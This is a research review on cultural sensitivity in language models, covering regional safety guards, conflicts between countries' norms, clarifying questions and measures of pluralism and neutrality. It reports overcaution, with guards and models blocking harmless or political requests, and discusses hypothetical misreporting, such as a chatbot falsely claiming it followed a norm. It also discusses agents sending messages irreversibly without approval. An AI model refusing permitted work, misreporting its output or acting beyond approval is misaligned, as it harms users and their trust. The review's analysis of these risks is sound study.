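Models often missed taboos that they could recognise when asked directly. On average, the ten models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when users asked about the sensitive act itself, but 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a larger task. Grok's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. Similarly, *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found that models with more knowledge of a culture did not give more respectful answers about it.

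### Safe because it didn't understand

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, which developers had built for a particular country's language. The paper's most striking figure, a correlation of −0.81, comes from these models and concerns only the attacks. Every reply to an attack is harmful help ($A$), an irrelevant or incoherent reply ($N$), or a proper refusal ($R$), so for each model

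$$A + N + R = 100\%$$

The correlation between $A$ and $N$ across the 27 models is −0.81, so models that gave less harmful help tended to give more irrelevant replies.

| Local model | Harmful help | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

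Param2 looks safer than Sarvam if we count only harmful help, although it hardly ever refused. To help with a disguised fraud, a model has to work out what the user wants and then write coherent instructions, and a weak model can fail at either step. This kind of safety may disappear as soon as the developer improves the model's language skills. Until then, the model is probably not much use for harmless requests either.

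Choi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation is arithmetic. The three shares add up to 100%, so $A$ and $N$ can't both be high. If all three varied equally from model to model, any two would have a correlation of −0.5. A simple count is better evidence. Of the seven local models that gave harmful help in less than 35% of cases, four produced more irrelevant replies than refusals.

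Local models did not make up for this by detecting local sensitivities. Most detected fewer than 15% of the sensitivities in their own country's scenarios, and the best, South Korea's EXAONE, detected 30%. Jais 2, a recent version of the Emirati model, detected 6% of the Emirati sensitivities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 81%.

### Harm according to regulators and according to residents

A safety filter for one country needs a definition of harm. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on 17 AI laws, bills and official guidelines, in 13 language settings. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and a text counts as harmful if it breaks the rule in question. Some rules concern content, while others impose duties on AI companies. For example, where companies must label AI output as "made by AI", a request for help in hiding that label counts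 as harmful.

How local the definition is depends on the documents behind it. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish settings are based only on the European Union's AI Act. The American rules draw partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zhao and colleagues treat the documents as policies to test against, not as current law.

They scored guards with F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful texts a guard catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

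$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Guard | Plain requests | Requests in official-sounding language | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The comparison favors BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues trained on their own data, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Both accept a written policy, so they received the relevant rule with each text. The other two had only the harm categories from their training, so they were unlikely to detect that a bureaucratic request broke a particular reporting duty. The table is still a good argument for guards that accept a policy as input, because a company can change the rule for each country. However, BabelGuard wrongly flagged 19% of the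 harmless requests in official-sounding language, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged almost none.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, relied on residents instead. Their 21,640 samples cover seven Southeast Asian countries, and their definition of harm includes anything that local tradition or regulation makes culturally inappropriate for people who live there. For requests built on things people shouldn't do in each country, four annotators judged every text, and a text was labeled "sensitive" if they reached no clear majority. For example, they disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family, which is legal but which some Thais consider improper. Insulting the family, however, has legal consequences.

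Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial filters. Their score runs up to 100 and measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above safe ones at any threshold. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open guard from Meta, scored 95.7 in the local languages on requests that mentioned local people, places or festivals but had a plain intent, and 47.4 on requests that depended on knowing a taboo. On average, the systems scored about 36 points lower on the taboo requests than on general harms, and the drop was nearly the same in English as in the local languages. Switching from English to a local language lowered scores by only 5 or 6 points, so better translation would leave most of the problem in place.

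The size of the drop is uncertain, because guessing earns a lower score when fewer texts are harmful. More of the taboo requests were sensitive, and the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe. But the guards also confidently scored sensitive texts as either safe or harmful, where a well-calibrated guard would have given them scores in between.

Telling a model to consider the country's norms helped only if its training had already covered them. The instruction raised the score of a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points in the local languages and lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) later trained safety filters on generated examples from the region. The largest filter averaged 79.5 on the benchmark's cultural requests, compared with 75.1 for Google's ShieldGemma.

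### Adapting a filter to Taiwan

Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom adapted the safety filter Llama Guard 3 8B to Taiwan. They collected real requests to a Taiwanese chatbot and posts from the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Software picked out the suspicious ones, and at least two people labelled each. To get more borderline cases, they had a model turn harmless requests into harmful variants, which people checked. They trained the filter on 16,267 prompts, about 7% of them harmful, and tested it on 665 others.

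| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 43.6% (58 of 133) | 6.0% (8 of 133) |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 2.6% (14 of 532) | 0.2% (1 of 532) |

About 69% of the harmful prompts that the original guard missed were phrased as casual questions. On Taiwanese forums, people often use such questions to imply hostility without stating it. Another guard, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the opposite mistake in its strict setting, blocking 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them political. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan.

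The test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, and the same team set the labelling criteria, so the guard would probably make more mistakes on other Taiwanese text. Its gains may not carry over to Singapore at all, even though users there also write in Mandarin.

### Adapting training data to many regions

Collecting local data for every country is expensive. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, automated the work for eight languages, starting from an English safety dataset:

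1. A model separates examples tied to a culture from those that apply anywhere, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. Another model rewrites the culture-bound examples for the target region, still in English. It changes names, food, festivals and similar references but keeps the message.
3. Four models label the new version, and the researchers keep it only if the majority label matches the original.
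4. Google Translate puts the text into the target language. The researchers translate it back and drop it if the safety label has changed.

Across eight test sets, an earlier guard trained only on English averaged an F1 of 64.2 out of 100. Training on translated examples raised the average to 81.7, and cultural adaptation brought it to 82.8. (The final version, with added attack examples and more filtering, reached 84.2.) Nearly all of the improvement came from covering more languages.

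The third step probably limits what adaptation can achieve, because it discards every example whose harmfulness changes with the region, and a regional filter needs those examples most. If a question about giving someone a green hat became offensive when the model moved it to China, the pipeline would discard it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms may miss harms specific to one culture.

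### A request that spans two countries

If a guard has accurate policies for two countries and a request involves both, the company could apply the stricter policy, the one for the user's location, or the one for the place where someone will use the answer. The table compares these choices for the green hat and for a comic sketch that insults the Thai king, assuming that the Dutch policy allows the sketch.

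| Request | Stricter policy | User's location | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in China wants to give a Saudi client a green hat | Wrongly blocks it | Wrongly blocks it | Allows it |
| A user in Saudi Arabia wants to give a Chinese man a green hat | Blocks it | Wrongly allows it | Blocks it |
| A user in Amsterdam wants the sketch for a party in Bangkok | Blocks it | Wrongly allows it, which puts the performers at legal risk | Blocks it |
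| A user in Bangkok wants the sketch for a party in Amsterdam | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it, which may put the user at legal risk |

The place of use is the best guide to which taboos apply, because the recipient is the person who might take offence. It isn't enough to determine which laws apply, since the user in Bangkok may be liable for writing the sketch even if nobody in Thailand sees it. A company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but it often can't tell where the answer will be used, because the request may not mention the audience. If the user plans to publish the text online, people in any country could read it, so the company would again have to apply the strictest policy in the world.

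The stricter policy makes only one mistake in the table, but most real requests are harmless, and each added policy brings its own false alarms. If $k$ countries' filters each wrongly block a share $f$ of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

At the 2.6% false-positive rate that Chu and colleagues measured before adapting their guard, two filters together would block 5% of harmless requests and ten would block 23%. Filters that share a base model will often make the same mistakes, so the actual figures would be lower. But the formula leaves out requests that a filter is right to block in its own country but blocks needlessly in another.

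Models can be overcautious even with one country's taboos. He et al. took questions about taboos from 77 countries and territories and changed a detail, often the country, so that the taboo no longer applied. GPT-4o-mini still answered about 20% of the altered questions in English incorrectly. Training models on taboos improved their knowledge but tended to make them more oversensitive, until the researchers added examples based on the World Values Survey.

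Sometimes neither policy is stricter. Tasawong and colleagues mention in *SEA-Guard* that Buddhist bathing takes place at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand. If each country considers the other's order improper, a filter that enforces both customs would reject every schedule for a joint celebration. Where one custom forbids more, choosing the stricter policy always favours that custom, so the manager's note to Amsterdam and Bangkok would always be indirect.

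A guard model that takes written policies as input could do better by checking a text against both countries' rules and reporting which one it breaks. BabelGuard-7B already names the broken rule and gives a reason. The company could then consider whether that rule applies to the user, the audience or both.

None of these benchmarks tests such a request. Each case in XL-SafetyBench is set in one country, Zhao and colleagues pair each text with rules from one language setting, and the Southeast Asian annotators judged texts for their own country. TWGuard covers only Taiwan, and CultureGuard adapts each example to one culture. *CrossLex* (2026) comes closer by testing whether models confuse the laws of China, California and Germany, but its focus is legal reasoning, and each answer depends on one jurisdiction's rule. The questions from He and colleagues would be a good starting point for a proper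 test, because researchers could put the giver in one country and the recipient in the other, then swap them.

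## Following one norm, stating an assumption or asking

A guard model can pass or block the manager's note to Amsterdam and Bangkok, but it can't decide how blunt the note should be. The chatbot that writes the note has to settle that somehow. It can silently follow one norm, follow one and tell the manager, write two versions, or ask which norm matters more. (It can also try to combine the norms, which sometimes works and sometimes produces a bland note.)

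### Four replies to the manager

Suppose again that the schedule leaves no time for testing. A chatbot that silently follows the Dutch norm returns only this:

> The schedule is wrong. It leaves no time for testing. Please send me a corrected version by Thursday.

The manager can send it at once, but nothing in the reply reveals that the chatbot dropped the request about Thai etiquette. A chatbot that follows the same norm openly puts a few lines above the same note:

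> I've assumed clarity matters more to you here than tact. The whole team will read this, so the wording may embarrass whoever in Bangkok worked on the schedule. I can soften it if you like.

Two versions might look like this:

> For Amsterdam: The schedule is wrong. It leaves no time for testing. Please send me a corrected version by Thursday.
>
> For Bangkok: Thank you for all the work on this plan. I'm a little worried that the schedule leaves no time for testing. Could you help me find room for it by Thursday?

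Both versions include the fault and the deadline. But colleagues forward emails, and an engineer in Amsterdam who sees the Bangkok version may wonder why only the Dutch office was reprimanded. Separate versions work best when the two groups have little contact, which is unlikely within a single team.

Finally, the chatbot can ask:

> If one note can't be both blunt and tactful, would you rather risk sounding harsh to Bangkok or vague to Amsterdam?

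The manager can answer in one word but has no draft until then. A chatbot could attach the same question to a draft, which would make this reply almost the same as the second one. The two replies differ in whether the chatbot does the work without waiting for an answer.

### Recognising an ambiguity without asking about it

Models seldom ask for clarification unless told to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. For example, the start date of a television series may depend on whether the user means the American or the British broadcast.

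Su and Cardie tested each model in two settings, both with and without relevant passages from Wikipedia. In the first, the model was asked to answer the questions, and another model recorded whether each reply included a clarifying question. In the second, the model was asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of the models, and its first two columns are for questions without passages.

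| Model | Ambiguous questions it recognised | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, no passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

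GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only about one in 300 of them. The paper's title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous and Qwen hardly distinguished the two kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

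The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but eight of the ten models asked for clarification less often when given them. The other two almost never asked in either case. A passage can improve the answer to one reading of a question without showing which reading the user meant. If the same is true of questions about customs, a chatbot that looks up a guide to Thai etiquette may become less likely to ask the manager for clarification.

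These models are old, and the prompt told them to answer, which discourages questions. Newer models may also rarely ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.4-mini ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but it rarely did once they set its reasoning effort above low. They suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and use little of it to consider whether they need to ask.

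### Teaching models which questions to ask

Training can change this. In October 2026, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask users about images they wanted. They define the value of a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

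Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the user's answer, $y$ a possible result and $U(y)$ its value to the user. The first term is the best result the model can expect after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect now. A question is therefore worth nothing if the model would write the same note whatever the answer. Asking the manager how many people work in Bangkok probably wouldn't change the note, but asking whether those people know the manager well could.

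To make training examples, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its final description included.

When Qwen could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the trained version recovered only 14% and the untrained version 15%, so training had improved the questions and not the guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

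In the test with real users, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs over 456 rounds. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and got images closer to the photograph. But the questions and answers were longer, and each round used more words in total (267 instead of 195).

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply a similar rule without training. Their method, REVOIR, lists what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers, and asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the user's effort, is higher than that of acting at once. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

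REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, because it could often learn as much by answering and waiting for a correction.

### Two true norms in one open request

All of this research concerns ambiguity in general, and none of it tests conflicts between norms. Someone who asks an ambiguous question usually has one meaning in mind, which the model has to discover, but the manager meant both halves of the request. If the model asks which reader matters more, the manager may never have considered the choice and would have to make it on the spot, or might ask for both. The people in the image study could look at the target photograph, whereas the manager has no finished note to consult.

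Nobody appears to have published a study that gives a model two true but incompatible regional norms in an open-ended request and records whether it flags the conflict, follows one norm or blends them. Of the nearest tests, those by Rahman and Salam and by Borah and colleagues used forced choices. Guo and colleagues include situations in which people have already misunderstood each other and someone must choose how to repair the damage, but they score the replies against reference answers.

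*CC-Mediation* tested whether six models could choose the turn at which a mediator should step into a ten-turn conversation. They chose correctly between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, and five of the six mostly chose too early a turn. Further training raised three models' accuracy to between 92% and 98%, but that training used artificial conversations much like those in the test. The benchmark then measures whether the mediator changes a speaker's attitude, so it has no category for a model that follows one side's norm or blends the two.

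It is therefore unknown how often current models would flag the conflict in the manager's note. Comparing the drawbacks of each possible reply helps to decide which one they should give.

### An illustration of the costs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that answering a question takes the manager 1 unit of effort, and that a silent guess about the manager's priority is wrong with probability 0.3. Sending a wrong note does harm equivalent to 10 units of effort. Reading a stated assumption takes 0.2 units, and if the assumption is wrong, asking for a new draft takes another 2. If the chatbot sends the note itself, the manager can't correct it first, so a wrong assumption does the full 10 units of harm.

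| Move | Expected cost if the manager sees a draft first | Expected cost if the note goes out at once |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| State an assumption | 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.2 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

For a draft, stating the assumption is slightly better than asking, and both are much better than guessing silently. For a note that goes out at once, asking is much better. Stating an assumption that the manager reads only after the note has gone out is slightly worse than guessing silently, because it takes time to read and comes too late to prevent a mistake.

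The ranking for drafts depends on $p$, the probability of a wrong guess. Stating an assumption beats asking only if $0.2 + 2p < 1$, or $p < 0.4$. The manager stated both norms with equal force, so a guess may be wrong about half the time. At $p = 0.5$, the left side of the inequality is 1.2, so asking is better even for a draft.

The table also assumes that the manager reads the assumption and acts on it. If that happens only with probability $d$, the expected cost becomes

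$$0.2 + 0.3\,\big(2d + 10(1-d)\big) = 3.2 - 2.4d$$

At $d = 0.5$ this is 2, twice the figure for asking. Stating the assumption is better than asking only if the manager would catch the problem more than about 92% of the time. A chatbot should therefore keep the stated assumption short and put it above the note, where the manager will see it before copying the text.

The table also leaves out a weakness of asking, because the figure of 1 assumes that the answer removes all risk. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or booking a group dinner. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person received broke a requirement that the chatbot already had, such as an installation deadline.

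People who had answered questions were more satisfied than the other group, but they spent less time reviewing each reply (55 seconds compared with 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% compared with 61%), so part of the effect is that the replies suited them better. But they accepted faults on topics the chatbot had asked about more often than other faults (60% compared with 43%). So after a question about tone, the manager may check the note's tone less carefully, even though a mistake there would do the most harm.

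### Drafting a note and sending it

The right-hand column of the table matters more as companies let models act as agents, which can send emails and book meetings on their own. A chatbot that drafts the note can usually state its assumption and continue, because the manager still has to send it. An agent with access to the team's mailing list should ask first, because it can't undo the embarrassment if someone in Bangkok reads "The schedule is wrong" in front of eleven colleagues.

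An agent can often avoid the choice by drafting the note and asking for approval before sending it, since sending is irreversible. The request can include the assumption. The delay could matter if the manager is on a plane and the team needs the correction today.

The agent might also find the answer without interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares a policy of always asking with policies that search for missing information first. In the manager's case, earlier emails to the Bangkok office could show how bluntly the manager usually writes. Those emails are better evidence about this team than a general profile of Thailand, though they don't show how people took them.

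A company can influence how often its agent asks. *LHAW* (2026) varied only how the system prompt described the user, from someone waiting to answer questions to someone the agent should interrupt only to prevent a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less as the prompt discouraged interruptions more strongly. A company that tells its agent never to bother busy staff may therefore unintentionally make it guess about culture more often without telling the user.

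### Objections to flagging

One objection to flagging a conflict between norms is that it lectures people. The manager named both customs in the request and doesn't need a paragraph on face in Thai society. This is a good argument against explaining the cultures, but a weak one against disclosing the choice, because the manager can learn which norm the chatbot followed only from its reply. A sentence such as "I've assumed that clarity matters more" provides that information. An explanation is more useful to someone who hasn't noticed the conflict, such as the user with the Thai passport who asks in Dutch for help with a refusal.

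Flagging also slows people down, especially when it takes the form of a question. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports on an AI agent that sets up engineering calculations from written instructions. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks whose instructions were complete. The researchers then limited it to questions about items it had marked as assumptions. This eliminated the needless questions, but the agent produced three fewer correct results because it failed to ask about some of its own assumptions.

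*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes questions more heavily if they take more effort to answer or if the agent could have avoided them. By that standard, asking the manager to describe both offices' attitudes to criticism would be penalized more than asking which of two risks to accept. A simple limit on the number of questions wouldn't make this distinction, so the agent may drop the wrong ones.

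The most serious objection is that flagging can stereotype. A warning that "Thais are offended by criticism" assumes that everyone in an office will react the same way, and it may be wrong about colleagues who have worked with the manager for ten years. CC-Mediation labels individual remarks rather than speakers because pairing countries with values carries a similar risk. A chatbot can likewise describe the effect its wording might have in this setting, as in "this may embarrass whoever worked on the schedule". It can also ask how well the manager knows the readers.

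A chatbot that softens the note for Bangkok without saying so still relies on the same stereotype of Thai readers, and the manager has no chance to correct it.

### Objections to deference

Deferring to one norm gives the manager a usable note in one step, and most notes about schedules don't need a discussion. The manager might even have chosen the same norm after some thought. But deferring silently hides the fact that the model, not the manager, made the choice.

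People change AI drafts, but not by much, which weakens the defense that the manager can read the note and change it. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 175 employees in Japan and the United States write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone and could edit AI drafts for the other two, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic.

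On average, about 87% or more of the text in the final emails came from the drafts. Compared with the emails they had written alone, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words after the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more after the indirect one. Drafts in the style of the participants' own culture changed their writing very little.

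To produce a large effect, Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts with the greatest contrast. They also analysed only people who had requested both drafts, which excluded about a third of the Americans. And a draft that resembles how someone already writes leaves little room for their style to shift. Still, these participants were writing in their own language and mostly kept a style that wasn't theirs. A Dutch manager who doesn't know Thailand well is less able than they were to notice how a note will come across in Bangkok.

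One misjudged note matters little, but if a model resolves every such conflict in the same direction, thousands of notes will follow one office's norms without anyone having decided that they should. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients may then adjust their expectations to match the emails they receive, though their experiment didn't test this.

Stating the assumption answers most of this objection and is still as fast as deferring. Models can probably learn to do it, since the version of Llama that Arif and colleagues trained on personal requests nearly always mentioned the usual custom too. Each of those requests involved only one country's custom, so the manager's note would be a harder test.

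If a model states which norm it followed, the statement also has to be true. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from English into Japanese. When the prompt specified a Japanese supervisor, the model replaced first names with family names and put apologies before some difficult points. The emails' directness barely changed, even with an explanation in the prompt that Japanese business communication is often indirect.

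A chatbot could similarly add Thai courtesies to the manager's note, leave the criticism as direct as before, and report that it had followed Thai etiquette. That would be worse than saying nothing, because the manager would stop worrying about how the note will be received in Bangkok. Describing the wording is safer, as in "this mentions the missing testing time in the first sentence", because the manager can check it without knowing anything about Thailand.

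## When a balanced answer becomes a bland one

A chatbot can also avoid choosing between the norms by giving the manager a note that praises everyone's effort and suggests "further attention to some areas". People can easily mistake this for a balanced answer. The difference is clearer when a user asks for advice.

Suppose a woman in Utrecht has a widowed father who can no longer live alone. Her relatives abroad expect her to take him in, most of her friends would choose a care home, and she asks a chatbot what to do. It could reply in any of these ways:

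- Several views: "Many people think children owe their parents care at home. Others think trained staff would keep him safer, and that you can't look after him well if you're exhausted."
- One view, hedged: "I'd choose the care home, though he may take it hard at first and you know him better than I do."
- A bland answer: "Every family is different, so take your time and choose what feels right for everyone."

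The answer that presents several views gives her reasons to weigh, and the answer that offers a hedged view gives her a recommendation she can reject. The bland answer would fit almost any family question, so it can't help much with this one.

### Counting the views in an answer

The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Overton pluralism is the aim of including all the reasonable views in that range when answering a contested question. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

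To measure this, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, defined the coverage of an answer as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of reasonable views the answer represents}}{\text{number of reasonable views people hold}}$$

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions. A weighted version counts each view by the share of people who hold it.

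Suppose a survey about the father finds that 45% of respondents think children should care for a parent at home, 30% prefer professional care, 15% want the relatives to share the work, and 10% would let the father decide. An answer that represents only the two most common views has a coverage of 2/4, or 0.5, and a weighted coverage of 0.45 + 0.30, or 0.75. The bland answer would score 0 on both, unless respondents thought it expressed their own view.

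Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on matters such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. An answer counted as covering a view if the group that held that view rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

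The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that covered one view per question would have scored 0.17, which implies that a typical question had about six views and the models represented a little over two. Together, the eight models' answers covered only 69% of the views. On the weighted score, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group each time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make those groups harder to satisfy.

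Coverage does not penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold. If the answer about the father added a third view that no respondent held, its coverage would still be 0.5, but its validity would be 2/3.

An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves views out. An earlier study had rated seven of the models for neutrality on the same 15 political questions. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between score and neutrality), though with only seven models this could easily be chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer offends neither party but also omits minority views, which is still plausible.

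*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views after the user revealed a belief. If the daughter mentioned that she was leaning towards the care home, she might hear less about why her relatives disagree.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Adding another view can raise an answer's OvertonScore but never lower it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read. They measure neutrality by approval instead. If $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are the approval scores that two opposing groups give to answer $y$, the most neutral answer is

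$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in P}\ |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

$P$ is the set of answers that can't be changed to gain approval from one group without losing approval from the other. If neutral answers didn't have to come from $P$, an answer that both groups hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested policy issues in the United States, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten Reddit posts about each, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered every post in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 people in the United States stated their own positions and each rated four answers. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

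| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
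| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Grok's usual answers pleased both sides almost equally, but other answers usually did better with at least one side and no worse with the other. Similar scores from two groups can therefore mean that an answer is equally mediocre for both.

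Participants' comments help to distinguish balanced answers from bland ones. Their complaints about answers they disliked included boilerplate talking points. Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the usual ones, but those who disliked a balanced answer complained more often about false "both-sides-ism". One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

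Each balanced answer contained an argument from both sides, so the balanced answers were not bland. The study included no deliberately vague answers, so it doesn't show how people would have rated those. The participants' approval also doesn't show that an answer would help someone decide, because they were reading replies to other people's posts and had no decision to make.

### How the neutral point moves with language

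A model's idea of a neutral answer also depends on the language of the prompt. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics, from immigration to public transport. For every combination, they located the model's neutral point as follows:

1. The model writes ten passages that argue for a position, ten that argue against it, and ten neutral ones.
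2. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two sides apart.
3. The classifier scores the neutral passages. Their average shows whether the model's neutral writing is closer to its own case for the position or its own case against.

Only 12% of all the variation followed a pattern. Of that portion, 62% involved the language of the prompt and 12% involved the choice of model. The other 88% of all the variation came from differences between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. A single neutral answer is therefore poor evidence of a model's overall stance.

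Amayuelas and colleagues found that languages did not lean consistently to one side across topics. On democracy, neutral passages in Arabic were closest to the case for and those in Japanese were closest to the case against, but on AI regulation the Japanese passages were on the favourable side. Thai and Swahili came closest to a consistent lean, with neutral passages nearer the case against than the average across languages on 12 of the 14 topics. This may reflect the translation, because the prompts reused the same few words for "about" or "regarding" on every topic, so a slightly critical tone in the Thai words would affect every topic. Swapping one such word for a synonym moved the neutral point by about 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language.

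Amayuelas and colleagues found no significant link between the neutral points and public opinion either, as measured by World Values Survey answers on 11 topics, though 16 languages are too few to rule one out. A Thai user who receives a neutral answer in Thai can't assume that it represents the middle of Thai opinion.

#### A scale for hedging

The study also used a model to score each passage for hedging, on a five-point scale that Amayuelas and colleagues adopted from Anthropic's tests of political even-handedness. The examples below apply the scale to the question about the father.

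| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No caveats or opposing views | "Choose the care home." |
| 2 | One minor caveat | "Choose the care home, though he may need time to settle." |
| 3 | Several caveats, but a clear position | "The care home is probably better, though it costs more and he may feel abandoned." |
| 4 | So many qualifications that they weaken the position significantly | "There's a case for the care home, but many people would think it wrong, and much depends on his health and your savings." |
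| 5 | A position that is hard to find | "Some families choose care homes and some don't, and either can be right." |

On average, the models hedged 0.43 points more when a prompt asked for the case against something than when it asked for the case in favor. The gap appeared in every language, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 points, and was about 1.6 times the average in English and German but small in Japanese and Swahili. It also varied between models, from 0.11 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse. These figures compare two sides within a language, so they don't show that models hedge more in English overall. They do show that someone who wants the case against a policy gets a weaker text than someone who wants the case for it.

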